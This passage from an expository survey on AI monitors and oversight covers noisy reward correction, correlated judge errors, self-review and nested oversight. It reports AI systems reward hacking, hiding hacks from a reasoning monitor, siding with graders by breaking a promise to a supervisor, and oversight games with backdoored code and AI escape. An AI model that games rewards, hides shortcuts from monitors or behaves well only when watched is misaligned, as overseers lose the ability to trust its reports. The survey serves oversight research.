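$$\frac{v - m}{1 - m - f}.$$

With $m = 0.2$ and $f = 0.1$, the corrected reward is 1.14 for an approval and −0.29 for a rejection. Right answers then receive an average reward of 1 and wrong answers an average of 0, as they would with a perfect monitor. When the denominator is small, the corrected rewards vary widely and training becomes unstable.

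A simpler correction needs only the false-alarm rate, which developers can estimate by having a small model recheck about 10% of the rejections. Gupta and Joshi report that the correction raised a score from 20.4 to 31.2 when researchers added false alarms that depended on the answer's format. With a real rule-based checker, the gain was only 1.2 to 2.8 points.

Neither correction is likely to stop a model from exploiting errors the monitor misses, and nobody has tested them on that problem. An average error rate does not describe an answer that always fools the monitor. In the example above, such a bluff would earn 1.14 every time, more than the average right answer. The miss rate also changes as the model learns to bluff, so an estimate from the start of training soon becomes useless.

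Stronger monitors have helped less than their accuracy suggests. Gupta and Joshi cite one that was far more accurate than a standard rule-based checker but raised the trained model's score by only 0.8 points. Another system consulted a small model whenever a rule-based checker rejected an answer. This raised the trained model's score by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step only 6% longer, but the study did not report how many wrong answers the small model approved.

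Developers can also harden a monitor by training it on the inputs that fool it. In one study in the survey, this cut the average number of wrongly approved answers per training run from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses that had occurred without it. But when the researchers searched again, they found new inputs that fooled the hardened monitors between 8.75% and 31% of the time. The study used only one pairing of monitor and trained model.

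Occasional ground truth may be more dependable. Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty verdicts with correct ones at regular intervals. Doing this in one training step out of ten overcame most of the damage from "Certainly" and from approving near misses, but preventing the "python" collapse required it in every second step. In most cases the models kept the rewarded habit and learned to combine it with correct working. The faulty program then approved every answer, so its approval no longer indicated whether an answer was right, and nearly all the learning came from the steps with correct verdicts.

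### An accidental penalty on written reasoning

A monitor may also read the model's written reasoning, where models often discuss shortcuts openly. If training penalises that discussion, the model can earn a higher reward by giving up the shortcut or by no longer mentioning it.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's reasoning also. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

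A monitor that counted suspicious words would have shown a large improvement while the problem grew. If the number of hacks is proportional to the signs of hacking in the solutions, unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled ($1.26 \times 36.4 / 11.2 \approx 4.1$). A monitor that relied on the model's admissions could have caught at most 89% of the hacks at the start and 64% at the end.

In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the grader, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. Hacking itself might have increased anyway as training went on, so the comparison does not establish that the penalty caused the increase. Google cites the result as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

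### Models that side with their grader

A model can also learn to work out what its grader wants and do that, whatever its users or developers want. This is hard to detect because the two usually coincide. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them in four steps:

1. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run that included no safety training.
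2. They trained one copy of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and memos, according to which the grader rewards one thing and OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite.
3. They trained another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. They gave both copies the same task and measured how differently they behaved.

The researchers swapped the preferences because, if the documents described only the grader, a loyal model might assume that its developers wanted the same thing. They checked the method on models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership, and it identified the right target each time on short Python tasks.

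In one task, the model could finish only by breaking a promise to its supervisor. When the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, a late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time. When they said the reverse, it broke the promise 9% of the time, which means it usually followed the grader in both cases. The rates for an early version were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 points to 78 during training. The tendency to follow the grader also rose on average across 14 coding tests, where the documents concerned harmless matters of style.

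The late version had broken its promise about as often before it read any documents, so its behaviour changed only when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty.

It is unclear how general this effect is. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find it. The o3 versions are also old and had no safety training. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, describes a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. This is good news, but a model that had learned to please its graders would also cheat less where it expected to be caught.

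### Using one monitor to train and to watch

Developers may want to use a good monitor to train a model and then to watch it in use. But training removes the errors the monitor catches and can make the ones it misses more common. The monitor will then raise few flags whether the model has become reliable or has learned to make errors the monitor misses. Developers can't tell which has happened from the monitor's recall before training, because that was measured on a different mix of errors. They need to measure recall again on the trained model's outputs, using ground truth.

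The Google result is a reason to keep some evidence out of the reward. Developers can reward or penalise only the final answer and leave the reasoning for a monitor to read. They lose a way to discourage bad behaviour early, but the reasoning remains more useful for finding out what the model is doing.

The o3 results suggest that keeping a monitor separate from training may not be enough. Højmark and colleagues count a monitor in everyday use as a grader. A model that tries to please graders might therefore behave well whenever it believes a monitor is watching, even one that played no part in its training. A low number of flags would then be weak evidence of how the model behaves when it believes nobody is checking.

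DeepSeek's contest results suggest that training on a monitor's verdicts can still work well. DeepSeek kept retraining its monitor as the model improved, so the monitor could learn about new kinds of error.

Developers can also reserve one monitor for testing and never train the model on its verdicts. Those verdicts can still influence which models the team chooses. If the team keeps adjusting its training until the reserved monitor stops flagging problems, it is partly selecting for errors that this monitor also misses.

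## What a second monitor adds, and who checks the monitor

Developers can add a second monitor to catch errors the first one misses. The second monitor can review the same work or check the first one's findings. Either way, it helps less the more often the two make the same mistakes.

### Two monitors on the same work

Suppose each of two monitors misses 20% of errors. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of errors. In practice misses tend to overlap, because some errors are harder to notice than others and because different models learn from much of the same text. If $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two miss rates and $r$ is the correlation between the misses, then

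$$P(\text{both miss}) = m_1 m_2 + r\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)}\sqrt{m_2(1-m_2)}.$$

This follows from the definition of correlation. The square roots are the standard deviations of the two monitors' misses, and $r$ times their product is the overlap beyond what chance would produce. If each monitor has a 20% miss rate and the correlation is 0.7, the rate at which both miss is 0.04 + 0.7 × 0.16, or about 15%. Adding the second monitor therefore cuts the miss rate from 20% to about 15%, rather than to the 4% it would reach if the misses were uncorrelated. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses the same formula for how often two models accept the same false claim.

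A second monitor also adds false alarms. If each monitor independently flags 5% of correct work and the system acts when either raises a flag, the false-alarm rate nearly doubles to $1 - 0.95^2$, or 9.75%. Acting only when both raise a flag reduces false alarms but misses more errors.

The table shows both rules. The last column gives the final error rate of a model that is wrong 2% of the time, assuming corrections fix 80% of flagged wrong answers and make 50% of flagged right answers wrong.

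| System acts on | Correlation | Recall | False-alarm rate | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | – | 80% | 5% | 3.2% |
| A flag from either | 0 | 96% | 9.75% | 5.2% |
| A flag from either | 0.7 | 85% | 6.4% | 3.8% |
| Flags from both | 0 | 64% | 0.25% | 1.1% |
| Flags from both | 0.7 | 75% | 3.6% | 2.5% |

Correction with a single monitor already does this model more harm than good. Adding a second monitor and correcting every answer that either one flags does even more harm, especially if the monitors are independent, because their false alarms then fall on different answers. Requiring two independent monitors to agree removes nearly all the false alarms and lowers the error rate to 1.1%. If the monitors have a correlation of 0.7, the same rule leaves the model slightly worse off than having no monitor.

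For a model that is wrong 20% of the time, counting a flag from either of two independent monitors works better than requiring both to agree. The first rule leaves an error rate of 8.5% and the second 9.9%, compared with 9.2% for one monitor.

### How many votes a panel is worth

Some developers use a panel of models and take the majority verdict. If $n$ judges give independent verdicts, each with variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of their average is $\sigma^2/n$. If every pair has correlation $r$, the variance is larger by a factor of $1 + (n-1)r$. The panel is then as informative as a smaller number of independent judges, its *effective number of votes*:

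$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families. The models read two sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. The correct label for each of the 1,000 items was the majority opinion of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, so the panel was equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only 1/0.391, or about 2.6, independent votes.

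The nine-judge panel's majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. A simulated panel of nine judges with the same individual weaknesses but independent errors was right about 94% of the time. On two similar tests, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, although independent judges would almost never be unanimously wrong.

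People often disagree about such sentences, so some of the models' "errors" may be reasonable readings that the majority did not share. But ambiguity does not explain the whole result, because the panel was worth only 2.7 votes even on items where at least 80% of people agreed. It was worth 2.0 votes on a different task, in which the judges chose the better of two responses and the correct answers were fixed.

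Kohli also tried other standard ways of combining votes, such as weighting the judges by their accuracy. The methods that gave stable results closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and the simulated independent judges. Asking the judges to reason in writing raised the correlation between their errors to 0.456.

A panel can still be a sensible choice for someone who does not know which judge is best, since finding out requires ground truth. The nine judges averaged 67.5% in the main test, so the panel scored 4.5 points higher than a judge picked at random would on average. Most of the panel's benefit came from the first five judges, which were worth 1.96 votes, while the other four added 0.22.

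### How alike different models' mistakes are

A *shared error* is a mistake that the monitor and the monitored model both make on the same item. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice questions that two models had both answered wrongly. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, pairs of models gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%.

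Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture shared more wrong answers. More accurate models also shared more wrong answers, even when their companies and architectures differed. Some of this overlap may come from especially tempting wrong options or mistakes in the answer key rather than from similar reasoning.

Shared errors matter because a judge without an answer key may in effect compare an answer with the one it would have given, and so approve a wrong answer that matches its own. When Kim and colleagues scored models this way, each judge overrated models less accurate than itself and underrated more accurate ones, because it could not credit a right answer to a question it had got wrong.

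Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that allows for accuracy. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions, so a high rate of agreement need not mean that they are similar. The researchers' measure is

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{agreement expected by chance}}{1 - \text{agreement expected by chance}},$$

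where the expected agreement is that of two independent models with the same accuracies. Observed agreement is the chance that the models pick the same option, given the probabilities they assign to each. Two models that make different mistakes therefore count as disagreeing.

Across 130 models, more accurate models from different developers were more similar to each other. Judges also gave higher scores to models more like themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Similar models were often more accurate, and controlling for accuracy lowered the correlation to between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, one Qwen judge rated a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a larger Llama model as 67% correct, although the Qwen model had scored 41% on the multiple-choice version of the test and the Llama model 51%.

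### Does a monitor from another family help?

Both of those studies compared models that had answered the same questions separately. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, tested monitors that check another model's findings. A judge first gave a verdict on each of 300 claims, using a fixed packet of evidence. A separate procedure then reviewed the same claims:

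1. Two models each proposed quotations that supported or contradicted the claim.
2. A program confirmed that the quotations appeared in the evidence.
3. An auditor decided what each quotation established, without knowing what the proposer thought it showed.
4. The program derived a verdict from the findings the auditor had accepted, or abstained if there were none.

This procedure's verdict replaced the judge's unless the procedure abstained. In one comparison, Qwen 3.5 27B was both judge and proposer, and the auditor was either the same model or Gemma 4 31B, which is from another family. When the judge was wrong and the procedure didn't abstain, the procedure was also wrong in 24 of 52 cases with the Qwen auditor and 32 of 59 with the Gemma auditor. The difference could be due to chance, but there was no sign that the Gemma auditor was more independent.

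Gemma's errors as a judge overlapped more with those of the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model than the errors of two Qwen models of different sizes did with each other. The overlap was 0.78 for Gemma and Qwen and 0.52 for the two Qwen models, on a chance-adjusted score like the one Goel and colleagues used, except that it counted only whether each verdict was right. Gemma and the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model were both wrong on 124 claims, and gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of them.

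Much of this overlap came from shared caution. One claim named two men who received eight months in jail for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the crime and the sentence but did not name the men. The smaller Qwen judge accepted the claim, as the human annotators had, but both larger models answered that there was not enough information. That answer follows from a strict reading of their instructions, so different instructions might have made the models' errors less alike.

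The second stage helped most when it combined a cautious model with a more decisive one. Using the smaller Qwen model to audit the larger one's findings raised the larger judge's score by 10 percentage points, to 186 correct verdicts out of 300, but the smaller judge also got 186 right on its own. A majority vote among five of the smaller judge's readings got 196 right, and adding the full procedure to a single reading by that judge got 195, at a similar cost. Every version of the procedure also replaced between 3.8% and 5.1% of the judge's correct verdicts with wrong ones.

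Gorbett and colleagues help explain why choosing a model from a different family helps so little. They compared 15 open models, using probes of each model's activations to judge whether claims were true. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other kind, the correlation also fell, but the share of false claims that both accepted rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

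If two monitors each miss 20% of errors, lowering the correlation between their misses from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share of errors that both miss from about 10% to 8%. But if the new, less correlated monitor misses 25% of errors instead of 20%, that share is back up to 9.5%. Developers choosing a second monitor therefore need to measure how often the pair misses the same errors, since they can't infer this from the monitor's own accuracy or its developer's name.

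### The same model in a fresh session

Using the same model again is easier than finding a different one, but models can be poor at correcting their own work. In *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), models often left an error alone in their own output but corrected the identical error when it came from someone else. This *blind spot* was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reports an average of 64.5% for fourteen open models, which fell by 89.3% when the word "Wait" was added after the error. The models were therefore able to correct many of the errors they had left alone.

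This suggests moving the work into a new conversation, where the model does not see it as its own. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 produce 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts, and planted five errors in each. The same model then reviewed them under different conditions, scored by F1, which combines precision and recall.

| Review | Precision | Recall | F1 |
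|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, with only the work | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| One review in the original session | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Fresh session, with the original instructions | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Second review in the original session | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

A review in a fresh session clearly did better than a second review in the original session, but not significantly better than a single review in the original session. The first version of the paper reported a significant advantage over the single review. Song withdrew that claim after finding that the advantage came from one of three runs and excluding another run whose records could not be verified.

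Song planted the errors, so they were not Claude's own mistakes. A fresh session can remove the influence of the earlier conversation, but it doesn't give the model knowledge it lacks. If the model wrote a false date because it had learned the wrong one, it will probably accept that date in any session.

### Finding shared errors without labels

Measuring how often two monitors share errors normally requires ground truth. Gorbett and colleagues devised a partial check that works without it. They give two models pairs of statements of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72." A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, even if nobody knows which. If both models accept both statements, they share an error.

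Suppose that two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false statement in 10 of them. In six of those 10, both also accept the true statement. The check establishes a shared error rate of at least 6%, while the real rate is 10%. In the other four, at least one model rejects the true statement, so the models don't both contradict themselves and the check detects nothing.

After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to answer "yes", the check revealed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' answers, depending on the dataset. It is least useful for models that rarely contradict themselves. Nearly all their errors are consistent, so two such models could share many errors and still score zero. The check also needs properly matched statements, which are easy to write for comparisons of numbers but much harder for a research plan.

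### The regress argument

A developer can also use a second monitor to check the first. This raises an old problem:

1. People can trust a monitor's verdict only if something has checked the monitor.
2. Whatever checks the monitor can also make mistakes.
3. Something must therefore check the checker, and so on without end.

Yampolskiy's *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (2016) traces versions of this argument through mathematics and computer science. The mathematician Cristian Calude and colleagues observed that people eventually run out of agents to check a proof, and that all of those agents could have made a mistake. Yampolskiy concludes that more checking can keep raising the probability that a proof is correct but can never make it certain.

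Few users of a monitor need the certainty that this conclusion rules out. They need to know whether another level of checking makes the system reliable enough for its purpose, and there are three main reasons to think it could.

### Checking a finding can be easier than making it

A monitor may have to search a whole codebase to find a bug, but whoever checks its report can start with the line it flagged. DeepSeek's meta-monitor relied on the same advantage when it judged whether the faults reported in a proof were real. If each level of checking is easier than the one below it, a person may be able to do the checking after only a few levels.

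This works only when the monitor flags an error. When it reports no errors, there is no finding to examine, so the next level has to repeat the search. Checking only the flags can therefore remove false alarms, but it can't catch errors the first monitor missed.

It also gives the last model in the chain a lot of influence. In the fact-checking study, two versions of the procedure with the same auditor reached the same verdict on 85% to 95% of claims, whichever models had proposed the findings. When the proposers were the same but the auditors were Qwen models of different sizes, the versions agreed on only 72% to 75%. A larger auditor did not make the verdicts more accurate.

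Pavlíček and colleagues also cite a study of fifteen models in which a model's ability to check answers depended on its ability to solve the problems, and stronger models' errors were much harder to detect. If the same is true of monitors' findings, better monitors' mistaken flags will be harder to recognise, and the checker will have to improve too.

### The chain can end in ground truth

A chain of models can end with something that is not a model, such as a proof checker or a database. This does not fully answer the regress argument, because a proof checker is also software and could have bugs. But those bugs are unlikely to coincide with a language model's mistakes. Mathematicians can also run several proof checkers, as Williams reports they did with the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Every checker would then have to miss the error in a faulty proof, which is much less likely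 than two models missing the same error.

The more serious limitation is that ground truth often answers a narrower question than the one people care about. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models without internet access and found that only about half of the legal norms the models cited were correct. The rest either were the wrong norms or did not exist. Looking up each citation in an official database would catch the invented norms, but not the real ones that do not apply to the case.

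Something similar happened in the fact-checking study when the researchers withheld the relevant evidence. One claim was that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals. The models quoted a passage from an unrelated story that mentioned a prank website called React 365, and presented it as evidence against the claim. The program confirmed that the quotation was genuine, the smaller Qwen auditor accepted it, and the procedure declared the claim refuted. The program's check was the only reliable one and had worked correctly, but it could not test whether the passage was relevant.

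Fixed rules can also reject good findings. Another claim was that tourism makes up 24% of Kenya's GDP, and the evidence gave figures of 10%, 10.9% and 8.2%. In one version of the procedure, both proposers and the auditor agreed that these figures refuted the claim, but the program blocked the finding because the claim did not state a period for the comparison. Similarly, the chemistry verifier flagged correct experimental band gaps because its database contained calculated values.

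Ground truth therefore ends the regress of monitors checking monitors only for the question it settles. Sometimes that is the only question, as when a failing test shows that a program crashes. Otherwise, a person or a model must still judge what the result means.

### Errors need only shrink at each level

The top checker doesn't have to be perfect if each level catches most of the errors the previous one missed. If every monitor independently misses 20% of the errors that reach it, one level leaves 20% of errors undetected, two leave 4% and three leave 0.8%.

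Now suppose that each monitor still misses 20% of errors overall, but that 10% of all errors are of a kind no available model recognises. Each monitor then misses one in nine of the remaining 90%.

| Levels | Missed if independent | Missed if 10% of errors fool every monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 10.0% |

In the last column, the second monitor provides most of the benefit and the fourth provides almost none. The correlation between two monitors' misses in this example is 0.44, not far above the 0.391 that Kohli measured. The probability of a correct result still rises with each level, as Yampolskiy expects, but levels off well below certainty. To get past that limit, a developer has to add a check that can detect the remaining 10%, such as a test, an experiment or a specialist's review.

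### Using each model to oversee a stronger one

*Nested oversight* is a chain in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which oversees one stronger still. Every level has to succeed, because an untrustworthy model at any level would go on to oversee the next. When several monitors review the same work instead, only one of them has to catch the error.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how well such chains might work. They had language models play four games in which a monitor tries to stop an opponent, and gave each model separate ratings for the two roles. The ratings use the Elo system from chess, so a monitor rated $E_M$ beats an opponent rated $E_O$ with probability

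$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_O - E_M)/400}}.$$

A monitor rated 400 points lower than its opponent wins about 9% of the time. The researchers then compared the ratings with the models' general skill, measured by their scores on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking. In three of the games, monitors' ratings rose faster with general skill than their opponents' did. The table gives the estimated success rate when the final model is 400 points above the first monitor in general skill.

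| Game | What the monitor has to do | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right answer after two models argue for opposite ones | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a hidden traitor among a group of players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malicious function in a program that passes its tests | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping a fictional company in a simulation | 9.4% |

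Debate looks much better than the others, but a judge who guessed would be right half the time. The researchers got the figures from lines fitted to the results of single games and did not run a full chain.

These estimates assume the best number of levels. With more levels, each monitor faces an opponent closer to its own strength and is more likely to win, but there are also more chances to fail. Suppose the final model is 800 points stronger than the first monitor, and that the game gives monitors a 400-point advantage over equally skilled opponents.

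| Levels | Skill gap at each level | Chance of success at each level | Chance that every level succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 400 | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| 3 | 267 | 68.3% | 31.9% |
| 4 | 200 | 76.0% | 33.3% |
| 5 | 160 | 79.9% | 32.6% |
| 8 | 100 | 84.9% | 27.0% |

Four levels are best here, but the chain still fails two times out of three. If monitors have no advantage over equally skilled opponents, a single level is best, which Engels and colleagues prove for games in which skill helps both sides equally. For example, with a gap of 400 points, one level succeeds 9.1% of the time and two succeed 5.8% of the time. Nested oversight therefore depends on finding tasks where the monitor has the easier job.

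The calculation multiplies the levels' chances of success as if the levels were independent. If the same weakness tends to cause failures at several levels, those failures will often occur in the same chain, and more chains will succeed than the calculation predicts. Correlation has the opposite effect on monitors that review the same work. The games are also much simpler than real oversight, and the researchers told the models to act as opponents. In Backdoor Code, more capable models were better at producing working backdoors, but those backdoors were no harder to detect.

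### When the evidence itself is correlated

In the games, someone can eventually tell who won. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers research where nobody can tell whether the answer is right, such as research into whether a new AI system is secretly pursuing its own goals. Developers might use AI agents to produce many studies of the system and then combine the results into one estimate of the risk. The paper argues that this estimate could be badly wrong even if the agents are honest and each study states its uncertainty correctly.

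The studies' uncertainties are correlated because the agents share training data and often the same underlying model, the studies rely on common assumptions, and the human reviewers share biases.

Suppose a system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and ten studies all find it safe. A safe system would pass every study, and an unsafe one would pass each study half the time. If the studies are independent, an unsafe system would pass all ten only once in 1,024 times, so the probability that the system is unsafe is about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the studies share a false assumption that would make any system look safe. The probability that the system is unsafe is then about 9%, and no number of further studies with the same assumption would lower it much.

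Anyone who knew about the assumption could include it in the calculation, as the example does. But researchers may not know which assumptions the studies share or how likely those assumptions are to be false. Kohli could measure the correlation between judges because the correct labels were available. According to the paper, existing proposals for overseeing strong models, including debate, have no good way to combine correlated evidence of this kind. These proposals break a hard question into easier ones, but someone still has to combine the answers.

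This is an argument about future research programmes, not an experimental result, and its strength depends on how many studies an assessment has to combine. A single decisive test would avoid the problem. Where no such test exists, the paper proposes trying methods on completed research problems whose results appeared after a model's training data ends. Researchers could then compare the model's combined estimate with what turned out to be true.
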